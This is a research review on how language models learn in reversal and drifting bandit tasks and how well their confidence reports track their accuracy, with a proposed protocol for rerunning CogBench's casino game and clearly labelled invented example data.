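In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. In their game, a space explorer chooses between two planets, and each visit wins or loses 100 gold coins. The model is told that the better planet may change several times, but not when. As in the casino game, the prompt includes a running list of past choices and results, and the model may answer only with a single letter. Wang, Ward and Zhang don't say whether Gemini and GPT-5.2 reasoned internally before answering.

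The game has three states. In one, the first planet wins 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent. Another reverses these odds, and in the third both planets win half the time. The state changes once the player has chosen the target planet on at least 7 of the last 10 trials, or after 16 trials if that doesn't happen. The states follow a set order under the fixed schedule, while under the random schedule the next state is equally likely to be either of the other two. Each model played 200 games of 250 trials under each schedule.

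After a win, all three models almost always stayed with the same planet. After a loss, they changed planets much less often than people did. Wang and colleagues also report regret, the expected cost of wrong choices after each change of state. A wrong choice lowers the chance of winning by 0.6, which they count as 60 coins, so dividing regret by 60 gives the number of wrong choices. (For people, this assumes that they faced the same odds.)

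| Player and schedule | Chance of changing after a loss | Trials before leaving the old planet | Wrong choices after a change | Wins out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, fixed | 0.04 | 19.6 | 13.5 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, random | 0.04 | 27.4 | 7.7 | 118 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fixed | 0.24 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 126 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, random | 0.21 | 10.1 | 5.3 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2, fixed | 0.24 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 120 |
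| GPT-5.2, random | 0.21 | 10.9 | 6.2 | 131 |
| People | 0.50 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 137 |

DeepSeek performed very poorly. It took an average of 20 or 27 trials to leave the old planet, but no state lasts more than 16 trials, so it often did not switch after a reversal and was still on the same planet when the next state began. Under the fixed schedule it won only 84 of 250 trials, below the 125 expected by chance.

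Gemini and GPT-5.2 were slower than people to leave the old planet, but this may not have hurt them. Under the random schedule, Gemini made fewer wrong choices than people and won almost as often. When one loss in five on the better planet is bad luck, a player who leaves after every second loss will often leave while that planet is still better. Total wins aren't a fair comparison, because a player who adapts quickly triggers the next change sooner.

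Wang and colleagues fitted learning models to the choices, with separate learning rates for wins and losses. In the simpler version, people's rates were 0.94 for wins and 0.76 for losses. Under the fixed schedule, Gemini's were about 0.25 for both, GPT-5.2's were 0.20 and 0.12, and DeepSeek's were 0.42 and 0.03. The inverse temperature, which is higher when choices follow the learned estimates more closely, was 1.3 for people and between 3.3 and 7.4 for the models. People reacted strongly to each result but chose somewhat erratically, while Gemini and GPT-5.2 changed their estimates slowly and followed them closely. DeepSeek hardly learned from losses. Wang and colleagues warn against taking these numbers literally, since a learner who detects reversals in some other way could produce the same high rates.

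Wang and colleagues also report that all three models persisted longer under the random schedule, and they suggest that the models respond to unpredictability by committing more firmly. Their measure of persistence allows a simpler explanation. Under the random schedule, the game can go from a state where the first planet is better to the even state and back. On average, this happens for a quarter of the states in which one planet is better. Wang and colleagues count a player who stays with the first planet throughout as persisting with the old choice, even though that choice is still right. This would lengthen the measured persistence and reduce the number of wrong choices, which is the puzzling combination they found.

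### Reversals on a regular schedule

Li and colleagues tested 16 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the early reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, on two tasks with reversals. In the first, one option won 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these odds swapped without notice after trial 20. The lowest-scoring models kept choosing as they had before the swap, while higher-scoring models adapted, mostly by staying with an option after a win and switching after a loss.

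Li and colleagues took a moving average of a model's last five choices as its estimate of the odds and compared this with the true odds. A model that always picked the better option would lose points, because it would be scored as if it had estimated a 100 per cent chance of winning when the true chance was 80 per cent. A model that picked the better option on only 80 per cent of trials would score higher, although it would win 68 per cent of the time instead of 80. The scores are therefore a rough guide to which models noticed the swap, but a poor measure of how well they chose.

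In the second task, one option always paid 1 and the other always paid 0, and they swapped every two trials, 20 times. A player who spotted the pattern could be right every time, but none of the 16 models did. Most kept using the rule of staying after a win and switching after a loss, which works badly here. Suppose the left option pays on trials 1 and 2, the right one on trials 3 and 4, and so on. A player who starts on the left and follows the rule wins the first two trials, loses trial 3 and switches, wins trial 4 and stays, then loses trial 5 and every other trial after that.

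People don't always spot such patterns either. In one of Marković and colleagues' experiments, only about a quarter of people who hadn't been told the schedule seemed to anticipate reversals, though those intervals were longer and the payoffs were random. The casino prompt announces the interval, so a model doesn't have to discover it, but the model still has to count trials and treat a reversal as more likely towards the end of each interval. The published results don't show whether any model does this.

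### Drifting payoffs

A drifting bandit is harder for language models than a reversal bandit, even when they can think before answering. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with 31 people on the 300-trial, four-armed drifting task. Some models answered directly, some were encouraged by a prompt to think out loud, and others had a built-in thinking mode.

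To separate the kinds of exploration, Zhang and colleagues added two terms to the softmax rule, so that the probability of choosing an arm is proportional to

exp(β × [Q + φ × S + ρ × repeat])

S is how uncertain the estimate Q is, and "repeat" is 1 for the arm chosen on the previous trial and 0 for the others. A positive φ means that the player seeks out arms they know little about, and a positive ρ means that they tend to choose the same arm again.

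Without thinking, the models fell behind the best possible earnings much faster than people did. Thinking brought them close to human level in some cases. It also generally raised φ, but not enough to produce effective directed exploration. For the Gemini and DeepSeek models that thought out loud, φ remained negative, so they still tended to avoid the arms they were unsure about. But in a two-armed bandit with fixed payoffs, thinking raised directed exploration in several models to human levels or above.

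This weakness should matter less in the casino game, where a bad run on one machine is enough to show that the other has become better. This difference may be one reason why the larger Qwen3 models could do better than people in that game with thinking on, while the thinking models that Zhang and colleagues tested on drifting arms at best matched people. But the two studies used different models, and nobody seems to have run the same thinking model on both tasks.

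## Running the task on a current language model

Anyone can rerun CogBench's casino game on a current model, but Coda-Forno and colleagues built it around the limits of the models they had, and several of its settings now distort the result. The procedure below changes most of the other settings but keeps the rules of the game, in which one machine pays an average of 60 dollars, the other pays an average of 40, and the two swap averages without warning every 18 to 22 trials.

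### Length and difficulty

A game of 400 trials would be better than one of 80, because the MetaRL.Ratio takes a few hundred trials to stabilize and an 80-trial game has only three swaps. Every prompt repeats the history of the game, at roughly 25 tokens (words or parts of words) per trial. That history reaches 2,000 tokens after 80 trials, and some of the models Coda-Forno and colleagues tested could read only 2,000 to 4,000. After 400 trials it reaches about 10,000 tokens, which was too many even for the GPT-4 they tested but is a small fraction of what current models accept. Wang and colleagues ran 250-trial reversal games this way, and Zhang and colleagues ran 300-trial drifting ones.

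The cost comes mostly from the language model rereading the history. With two questions per trial and an average history of 5,000 tokens, it reads about 4 million tokens per session. If that is too expensive, researchers can run five separate 80-trial games and fit the learning models to them together. There are then 15 swaps instead of 19, and the language model has to start learning from nothing five times.

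A longer task may not produce enough mistakes on its own. A model that is right on 93 per cent of trials makes about 6 mistakes in 80 trials and 28 in 400, which is still few for judging whether its confidence drops when it is wrong. The harder condition, with a standard deviation of 16, is therefore worth running too. Misleading payoffs are more common there, so a swap is harder to notice. The prompt then needs a correction, because it gives the payoff range as 20 to 80 dollars. With a standard deviation of 8, fewer than 1 payoff in 100 falls outside that range, but with 16 about 1 in 9 does.

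I would delete the reminder that good results require exploring both machines, because a model that understands the swaps gains nothing by exploring. The reminder could lead the model to pick a machine it believes is worse, and its low confidence in that choice would then reflect obedience to the reminder as much as insight.

### Sampling

At temperature zero, as in the 2024 version, the spread of a model's ten games shows how much its results depend on luck in the payoffs, but not how much the model would vary if it faced the same payoffs again. Researchers can separate the two by drawing ten payoff sequences in advance, with a payoff for each machine on every trial, and having every model play the same ten sequences three times each at temperature 1. The error bars from a model's thirty sessions describe only that model and can't support a claim about language models in general.

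Temperature 1 is a sensible default. In pilot runs, Wang and colleagues found that lower settings did not improve choices and sometimes made them worse. Much higher settings also cause problems. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave three models two-armed bandits with fixed odds under four sampling settings. At temperature 2, Gemini-2.5 picked the better arm on 65 per cent of trials, down from 98 per cent at temperature 0, and about 2 per cent of its answers were invalid. For the most part, though, raising the temperature changed the models' underlying strategy very little.

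The same experiments showed a bias towards the first option named. On the first trial, the models almost always chose planet X over planet Y. When both planets paid equally often, this small preference could become a lasting one. At temperature 0, one planet got 80 per cent or more of the choices in at least 90 per cent of each model's games. The casino prompt names machine J before machine F, so swapping the order in half of the sessions and letting each machine start as the better one equally often would balance out this bias. In their reversal game, Wang and colleagues checked both the order and the letters and found similar learning either way.

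Some answers will be invalid. In the fixed-odds experiments, an invalid answer counted as a choice that earned no reward, which mixes formatting errors with bad decisions. It is better to ask again with a short correction, up to five times, and to keep a count, as Wang and colleagues did in the reversal game.

### Asking for confidence

The 2024 prompt ends with the start of the model's answer, "I am confident at 0.", and the model fills in the digits, so it can never report full certainty. This cap has little effect on the score, since reporting 0.99 instead of 1 on a right choice lowers that trial's QSR by only 0.0001. The score would fall more if the model misread the format and wrote "1" for full certainty, because the completed answer would be 0.1, which means near certainty that the choice was wrong.

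The scale is also a problem because it puts "this was a guess" at 0 instead of 50 per cent. Researchers can instead ask for the probability, from 0 to 100 per cent, that the machine just chosen currently has the higher average, and let the model write a whole number. A model that picks a machine it estimates is probably worse can then report 10 per cent. Verbal categories are an alternative. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten, each with its probability range printed beside it, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Verbal categories give coarser data, and models may not use every level. In one of Servajean and Servajean's tasks, Mistral-Medium used essentially two points of a five-point scale.

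Asking the confidence question in a separate request after the choice, as Coda-Forno and colleagues did, lets the experimenter later ask the same question about the same choice in different words. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two model families about the same fixed answers with differently worded but equivalent prompts, and the reported confidence moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. That is as large as many of the differences researchers want to interpret, so it is safer to use at least two wordings and report both results. The number of replies that contain no readable number should also be recorded. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) treats this as a failure separate from poor calibration, and dropping those trials without reporting them would hide it.

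Besides asking the model to state its confidence as a number, the experimenter can read the probability the model gave to the letter it chose, if the provider reveals it, or ask for the same choice many times and count how often the answers agree. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, point out that the counting method resembles a theory of human confidence in which people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree.

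In this task, repeated sampling and reading the token probability can give the same result. If the model answers with a single letter at temperature 1, without reasoning first, the share of J answers approaches the probability of the token J as the number of samples grows. Sampling is then a slow way to estimate that probability. With ten samples and a true value of 70 per cent, the typical error is 14 percentage points. Sampling is more useful when the provider hides the probabilities or when the model reasons before answering, since the reasoning may differ each time.

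Researchers have not settled which source of confidence best separates right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and Peters report that token probabilities usually do this better than stated confidence. But Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that the result can depend on how one measures the probability. Using five open models and four sets of questions, they kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer.

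| Source of confidence | Average area under the type-2 ROC curve |
|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.70 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.57 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.76 |

So take the token probability from the exact prompt in which the model made its choice.

Agreement did worse than stated confidence in the comparison by Meyer and colleagues, with areas of 0.77 and 0.79 for the two model families, against 0.96 and 0.94. They drew only three extra samples per question, so agreement could take only four values, which must have lowered its areas. They also found that six of the 17 wrong answers had unanimous support, and more samples would not fix this problem. A model that is slow to leave a machine after a swap will make the same mistake in every sample, so agreement will be high where it should be low.

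### What the history contains

When a model rates its twentieth choice, the history in the casino prompt contains its previous nineteen confidence ratings. The easiest way to produce a plausible number is to write one like the last few. The result would look like confidence leak, even though nothing has carried over inside the model. People in Leuven could use their earlier ratings only by remembering them.

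An experimenter can show the model its past confidence ratings in half of the sessions and omit them in the other half. When they are omitted and each question is a fresh request, no rating can directly influence the next one. Any resemblance between successive ratings must then come from the choices and payoffs, or from a general tendency to use certain numbers. The difference in lag-one autocorrelation between the two versions estimates how much the model copies its past ratings.

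An experimenter can test this more directly by raising every past report in a finished session's history by 0.2 (stopping at 1) and asking the model for its current rating again. The machines and payoffs are the same, so the rating should not change if it depends only on the evidence. If it rises by 0.1, the past reports carry about half the weight in the rating.

### Reasoning before the answer

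Coda-Forno and colleagues limited answers to one token, which ruled out written reasoning. Many current models reason by default, so a test without reasoning may describe them poorly. But allowing it makes the confidence reports harder to interpret. For example, a model that has been sure of machine J might get 43 dollars from it and choose it again. In its written reasoning, the model might then apply Bayes' rule, calculate a 68 per cent probability that J is still the better machine, and report 68.

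That is an excellent confidence report, but the model may have produced it just by solving a probability problem. The prompt supplies nearly all the information needed, and the answer would be 68 per cent no matter who had chosen J. If the model gets its ratings this way, a high score on the casino task gives little reason to expect it to notice when its answer to a medical or legal question is doubtful, because nobody has told it the odds there. An ability to monitor its own decisions ought to help both on the casino task and on such questions.

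Some researchers would still call the calculation metacognition. In their Backward model, Ershadmanesh and colleagues assume that confidence comes only from the estimates used to make the choice. By that standard, a person who worked out the 68 per cent would show metacognition, so a model that did the same should too. Servajean and Servajean set the question aside, arguing that for someone relying on the ratings, what matters is whether they predict correct answers. Steyvers and Peters describe a more demanding view, on which human confidence usually rests on a second representation that evaluates the one behind the choice. They doubt that language models form this second representation without being prompted.

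The experimenter can find out where the confidence ratings come from, without settling the definition of metacognition, by running the task in three ways: with reasoning off throughout, with reasoning on only for the choice, and with reasoning on for both the choice and the confidence rating. In the second version, the experimenter removes the written reasoning before asking for confidence. If the ratings separate right from wrong choices only in the third version, the model needs to work out the odds in writing. Good ratings with reasoning off can't come from a written calculation, though the model may still do something equivalent internally.

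All models in a comparison should run with the same settings. Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with thinking turned off, so a difference between those two could come from the reasoning settings instead of the model.

### Three controls

The ideal observer is given the payoff distributions and the 18-to-22-trial schedule. It should count trials, because the language model can also count them from the numbered history. The block-length model of Ershadmanesh and colleagues will work with the true schedule in place of its fitted beliefs about the schedule. Having it play the game shows how good choices can get. It then receives the language model's choices and payoffs and rates each choice. Its area under the type-2 ROC curve on those trials is a fair estimate of how well anyone could rate the choices from the record alone.

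A second control uses the same confidence rating for every choice, equal to the share of choices that the language model got right. This rating doesn't distinguish one choice from another, so a language model with a lower QSR than this control would have scored better by reporting its average accuracy every time.

The yoked control tests whether the model's confidence depends on having made the choices itself. The experimenter replays one of the model's completed sessions to it, trial by trial, with the same machines, choices and payoffs, but describes the choices as another player's. This time the model only rates the chance that each choice was the best.

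One known bias complicates the comparison. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models multiple-choice questions with an answer placed either in the model's own message or in the user's. The models were more confident when the answer was in their own message, by an average of 18 percentage points when they stated a percentage and 27 when they chose a verbal category. The effect varied widely between models, and for the larger Llama model it was under 3 points by either method. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this "ownership bias", but they tested every answer option in the model's message, including ones it would never have picked. The bias therefore seems to depend on where the answer appears in the conversation, not on who came up with it.

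The yoked condition should therefore change one thing at a time. One version leaves the choice in the model's own message and changes only the description, from "you chose" to "the other player chose". Another keeps "you chose" but moves the choice into the user's message. Both the original and the replay should leave out past confidence reports and all earlier reasoning, because otherwise the model would have more information in one than in the other.

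| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| QSR no higher than the constant control's | The reports add nothing useful to the model's average accuracy |
| Area close to the ideal observer's | The model uses nearly all the evidence in the record |
| Same ratings for its own choices and the other player's | The record is enough to explain the reports |
| Higher ratings for its own choices, same area | Ownership affects the level of confidence but not the insight |
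| Larger area for its own choices | The model may know something about its choices that the record doesn't contain |
| Smaller area for its own choices | The model judges less well when it has a choice to defend |

Equal ratings would not prove that the model lacks insight into itself, because the second reader is the same network. A record that made it uncertain the first time will probably do so again. It would help to have a different model of similar accuracy rate the same choices, because that model would have its own pattern of uncertainty about the record.

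### Fitting the learning models

Fitting the Forward and Backward models takes more care with a language model than with a student. When Wang, Ward and Zhang fitted the simple learning rule in their fixed-odds experiments, the inverse temperature was close to the maximum they allowed (5) in nearly every condition. The language models chose so consistently that high and very high values fit the data almost equally well. A study should therefore report how many fits end at such a limit and check whether a wider limit changes the performance of the simulated players.

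A current model that understands the swaps will also score higher than the simple rule, which never updates the machine it didn't choose. The version with separate learning rates and an update for both machines is a better starting point. Any version needs a check of the Forward model's performance against the language model's actual accuracy. If one is 0.70 and the other 0.93, the ratio compares two models that both imitate the language model poorly. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) comes with a software package, rlfit, and demonstrates it on data from nine mice in a two-armed reversal task. The Backward fit will probably need its own code because it minimizes a different quantity, the squared gap between modelled and reported confidence.

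### A worked comparison of two models

All the data in this example are invented. Models A and B each play 400 trials, split into 20 stretches of 20. To keep the arithmetic simple, each model behaves the same way in every stretch, including the first.

| Trial of the stretch | Model A's choice | Model A's report | Model B's choice | Model B's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 0.95 | wrong | 0.80 |
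| 2 | wrong | 0.95 | wrong | 0.50 |
| 3 | right | 0.90 | wrong | 0.45 |
| 4 | right | 0.85 | wrong | 0.40 |
| 5 | right | 0.90 | right | 0.55 |
| 6 | right | 0.95 | right | 0.65 |
| 7 | right | 0.95 | right | 0.75 |
| 8 to 20 | right | 0.95 | right | 0.80 |

Model A changes machines after two bad payoffs, but its confidence drops only once it is already choosing correctly again. Model B's confidence drops after the first bad payoff, but it changes machines only after four.

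The QSR is 1 minus the average squared gap over a stretch of 20 choices. Model A's two mistakes contribute 2 × 0.95² = 1.805 and its 18 right choices contribute 0.08, for a total of 1.885 and a QSR of 1 − 1.885/20 = 0.906. Model B's four mistakes contribute 0.64 + 0.25 + 0.2025 + 0.16 = 1.2525 and its right choices contribute 0.9075, for a total of 2.16 and a QSR of 0.892, which is lower than Model A's.

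The next step is to fit both learning models to each player and run the fitted models on the task. This requires a computer, so the Forward and Backward performances here are also invented, at levels similar to those of the Leuven students.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| QSR | 0.906 | 0.892 |
| QSR of the constant control | 0.910 | 0.840 |
| QSR after CogBench's stretching | 0.825 | 0.919 |
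| Area under the type-2 ROC curve | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Forward model's performance | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Backward model's performance | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| MetaRL.Ratio | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Ratio after subtracting chance | 0.40 | 0.86 |

Model B has a much higher MetaRL.Ratio than Model A. Model A's confidence reports stay high through two bad payoffs, so the Backward model fitted to them learns slowly and performs poorly. Model B's reports imply almost as much skill as its choices do. Model B still ranks higher after subtracting chance performance, so variation in the ratio's floor doesn't explain the ranking.

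Model A scores higher on the QSR only because it makes half as many mistakes. The constant control shows this without any model fitting. Model A would have scored slightly higher by answering 0.90 every time, while Model B scores 0.05 above its own constant. CogBench's stretched QSR also favours Model B here, but for a poor reason, since it converts Model A's confidence of 0.85 in a correct choice to 0, as if the model had been certain the choice was wrong.

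Someone who can double-check a fifth of the choices would be left with about half as many mistakes from Model B as from Model A. Checking every trial where Model B reports confidence below 0.6 means checking 80 trials, which catches 60 of its 80 mistakes and leaves 20. Model A makes only 40 mistakes, but it reports its highest confidence on all of them. Its 60 lowest reports are all on right choices, and the other 20 checks have to be picked at random from the 340 trials with the highest report, so they would catch two or three mistakes and leave about 38.

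## What other experiments show about language models judging their own choices

Most experiments on how well language models judge their own choices use quiz questions or short texts instead of slot machines. The model answers and then rates its confidence, or it can decline to answer or pass the question to someone else. These experiments cover newer models than the 2024 casino game did, and in some of them researchers examined the model's internal workings or retrained it. But the right answer to a quiz question never changes, and getting it right depends on what the model learned before the test. In a changing bandit, the model has to learn the odds from payoffs as it plays, so a model that does well on a quiz may still do badly on the casino game.

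### Two explanations for good confidence reports

Suppose someone asks a model who won a minor engineering award in 2010, and it reports 40 per cent confidence in its answer. It may have given several names similar probabilities, and the report may reflect that uncertainty. Or it may have learned that questions about minor awards are hard, in which case it would report 40 per cent for all of them, including those it reliably answers correctly. Over a whole quiz, either process could produce higher average confidence for right answers than for wrong ones.

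Researchers disagree about whether language models have metacognition. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists some experiments that found behaviour resembling metacognition and others that found models judge themselves poorly. It also describes a more sceptical view, that models only reproduce patterns of self-assessment from their training text.

Some researchers credit a model with metacognition only when it uses information that an outside observer lacks, as Ackerman (2025) explains in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*. The yoked control for the casino game applies the same idea by presenting a model's choices as someone else's.

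### Ratings of single sentences

Servajean and Servajean had three models judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The models rated their confidence on at least 10,000 sentences per task. Their M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three fell short of an ideal observer in every task. GPT-5's ratio was 0.16 higher than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's in the first task and 0.21 higher in the second. Mistral-Medium's varied by up to 0.20 between tasks.

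These ratios may be somewhat too high, because some sentences are much easier to classify than others, and Rahnev and Fleming found that mixing easy and hard trials inflates the M-ratio. The ratios also fit both explanations, since a model could rate its confidence by how ambiguous a sentence would look to any reader, without using any information about its own answer.

In a second set of experiments, the prompt said that one of the two possible answers carried a high risk if it was wrong. All three models then gave that answer less readily in most cases, and GPT-5 did so in every task. Servajean and Servajean measure this with the criterion c from signal detection theory:

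c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A model with a d′ of 2 and a criterion (c) of 0 recognises 84 per cent of written sentences and mistakes 16 per cent of spoken ones for written. If "written" is the risky answer and c rises to 0.6, the model recognises only 66 per cent of written sentences but mistakes only 5 per cent of spoken ones for written. GPT-5's criterion moved at least 0.6 from zero in every task.

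A model that switched some of its answers at random would also make fewer risky mistakes, but its d′ would fall. In 19 of 27 comparisons, d′ did not change significantly, which suggests that the models mostly switched their answers on borderline sentences. So they seem to use the strength of the evidence when they choose, as well as when they rate their confidence.

These tasks required no learning, because the model saw each sentence in a new conversation. So the M-ratios can't predict how a model would do on the casino game, where confidence depends on a record of payoffs. Servajean and Servajean recommend bandit tasks as a next step because their own tasks involved no exploration.

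### Acting on confidence

A model can produce a believable confidence rating by imitating how people write about their doubts. Ackerman therefore measured what models do instead of what they report. In his Delegate Game, a model first sees 50 questions that it and a fictional teammate have answered, with feedback on the teammate's answers. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, with the goal of maximizing the team's correct answers. Ackerman had already tested the models on the same questions, so he could check whether they passed on the ones they tended to get wrong.

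He tested 17 models on scientific reasoning and obscure facts, in multiple-choice and short-answer form. He controlled statistically for clues that make a question look hard, such as its topic, length and, where available, people's ratings of its difficulty. For some models he also controlled for the model's own guess about how many college-educated people would know the answer.

The remaining correlation between earlier success and the decision to answer was never above 0.3, so earlier success accounted for at most about 9 per cent of the remaining variation. Few models showed this correlation on all four sets of questions, though newer ones generally did better. The correlation was higher when Ackerman replaced earlier success with how evenly the model had spread its probability over the options, reaching nearly 0.5 for the best model. This is a fairer test because a model can put most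 of its probability on a wrong answer.

Some models rarely passed a question to the teammate, even when the teammate had a perfect record. A low score can therefore reflect a habit from training rather than a lack of insight. The same could happen in a bandit task if a model had learned to sound confident or to stick to its decisions.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports a simpler experiment in which models could decline to answer. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions. It then received the same questions with a fifth option, to decline. It was much more likely to decline if it had given its original answer a low probability. When that probability, corrected for overconfidence, was 0.1 higher, GPT-4o was about 12 percentage points less likely to decline.

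Yet GPT-4o avoided surprisingly few mistakes this way.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the option to decline | 637 | 363 | – |
| With the option to decline | 300 | 134 | 566 |

If its answers otherwise stayed the same, GPT-4o gave up 337 right answers to avoid 229 wrong ones. It declined 53 per cent of the questions it would have got right and 63 per cent of those it would have got wrong. (Its preferred answer did stay the same on 82 per cent of questions.)

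The probabilities contained enough information for the model to do far better. On a separate set of questions, they distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90. If the same held here, and the probabilities for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, answering only the 434 questions with the highest confidence would have made about 94 per cent of the answers right, instead of the actual 69 per cent. The wording of the prompt may partly explain the gap, since it included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one.

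GPT-4o only loosely followed confidence thresholds set in its instructions. When told to decline below 46 per cent, it still declined about half the time at a corrected confidence of 80 per cent.

Jason Wang (2026) argues in *MIRROR* that this kind of gap between knowing and acting is general. He measured the accuracy of 16 models in eight subjects, then gave them tasks with two parts, each from a different subject. The models could do a part themselves, use a tool or hand it over. He counted a confident failure whenever a model attempted a part from one of its weak subjects and got it wrong.

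| What the model had to help it | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.600 |
| Its own scores by subject | 0.605 |
| Its scores and instructions on how to use them | 0.514 |
| An outside program that enforced handovers based on the scores | 0.143 |

The last row is hardly a fair basis for Wang's conclusion that outside control works and self-knowledge doesn't, because the measure covers only weak subjects and leaves out unnecessary handovers. A program that handed over every part from a weak subject would score zero without any insight from the model. Of the handovers, 39 per cent were unnecessary. When the helper who took over was right about half the time, overall success rose from 37 to 48 per cent, a real but much smaller improvement.

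The top two rows are more informative. Models that saw their own scores did no better, but they improved somewhat once they had instructions, so they may not have realised what the scores were for.

Wang also reports that all the models were overconfident, but his main measure can't show this. It is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy with and without having to bet on its answers, so it ignores the size of the bets and can never be negative. The models' average Brier score of 0.315 is better evidence of poor confidence reports, since someone who always reported 50 per cent would do better, with 0.25.

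A model is weak in the same subjects from one question to the next, but in a reversal task its performance weakens and recovers with the swaps. Wang's result is therefore only a reason to suspect that telling a model it tends to be overconfident after a swap might not help unless the prompt also includes instructions for dealing with it.

GPT-4o's tendency to decline when unsure is more likely to carry over to the casino game. Adding a button that skips a trial for a small, certain payoff could test this. The tendency would help only on trials where the model was unsure, so a model that was still confident in the old machine after a swap would keep playing it.

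### Looking for a signal inside the model

To test whether GPT-4o was declining questions simply because they were hard, Kumaran and colleagues had it answer each question 20 times with the options in different orders, and measured difficulty by the share of answers it got right. Its confidence on a single run predicted declining far better, with an effect about ten times as large. The topic and wording of the questions also explained little about which ones it declined. GPT-4o was therefore doing more than avoiding the questions it usually got wrong, although a question can look hard even if the model usually gets it right.

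They then altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They first recorded this activity on 25 questions where its confidence was high and 25 where it was low, all answered correctly, and took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference on new questions made the model decline fewer of them, and subtracting it made the model decline more. It declined between 7 and 66.5 per cent of questions with these changes, compared with 28 per cent without them.

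This shows that the activity Kumaran and colleagues changed affects the decision, but it is weaker evidence that the activity represents confidence. They ranked questions by how much more probability the model gave to its best answer than to declining, so the difference in activity between the two groups may reflect the model's inclination to decline as much as its doubt about the answer. They estimate that about two-thirds of the effect passed through confidence, but they measure confidence by the same gap in probability, which largely determines whether the model declines. Recording the activity when the model could not decline would have been a cleaner test.

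Another result from Gemma limits how useful such a signal could be to the model. Kumaran and colleagues trained a simple predictor on the model's activity just before it answered. The predictor separated right answers from wrong ones with an area under the ROC curve of only 0.59, slightly worse than the 0.62 from the model's own answer probabilities. They found no sign that the model had any information about its accuracy beyond those probabilities. The model acted on its confidence, which is useful only to the extent that confidence matches accuracy.

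In Ackerman's other experiment, the Second Chance Game, the model sees a question it answered earlier, but not the answer it gave. It is told that the answer was wrong and asked for a different one. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have answered and avoid that answer. Knowing which questions are hard isn't enough to win the game.

A model may also change its answer merely because the prompt is different, so in a control condition the prompt says that the earlier response was lost. Ackerman scores the extra changes as a share of the largest possible increase:

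score = (changes when told it was wrong − changes in the control) / (1 − changes in the control)

A model that changes 40 per cent of its answers when told they were wrong and 20 per cent in the control would score 0.25. Newer models tended to do better, but the effects were modest. According to Ackerman's 2026 summary, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini succeeded on both sets of questions in a way that simpler strategies, such as choosing at random, couldn't explain. They tended to switch to what had been their second choice.

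Question difficulty alone can't explain this result, because knowing how hard a question is doesn't reveal which answer the model gave. But an outsider tempted by the same wrong answers might do just as well by answering the question itself and then avoiding the answer it gave. The game also has little bearing on a two-armed bandit, where a player who learns that its choice was wrong only has to pick the other machine.

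More direct evidence comes from experiments modelled on neurofeedback, in which people watch a reading of their own brain activity and try to change it. In the versions for language models that Liu, Gani and colleagues describe, a model receives examples linked to its own internal activity and then has to report or change that activity. Models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters often did better than chance, but they could monitor only part of their activity, and did so more easily when it had a recognisable meaning. When it did, an outsider might also be able to guess the reading from the text. These experiments show that models have some access to their internal states, but not that they use that access to judge a choice between slot machines.

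### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Models that know little about their own accuracy may be able to learn to predict it. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict how well they would answer multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made each prediction before answering, without writing out any reasoning. The test questions covered different topics from the training questions.

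Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, a confidence score read from the models' internal activity had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the measure of confidence also changed, but the gain was large for every model and every set of questions.

Yax and colleagues then asked what the models had learned. They compared the predictions with two properties of the original model's answers. Accuracy is the probability it gives to the right option. Consistency is how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option is right:

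consistency = 1 − entropy / log(number of options)

Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model is certain of one. If a model gives 97 per cent probability to one of four options and 1 per cent to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. If the favoured option is wrong, its accuracy is 0.01, so a confidence report based on consistency would be badly mistaken.

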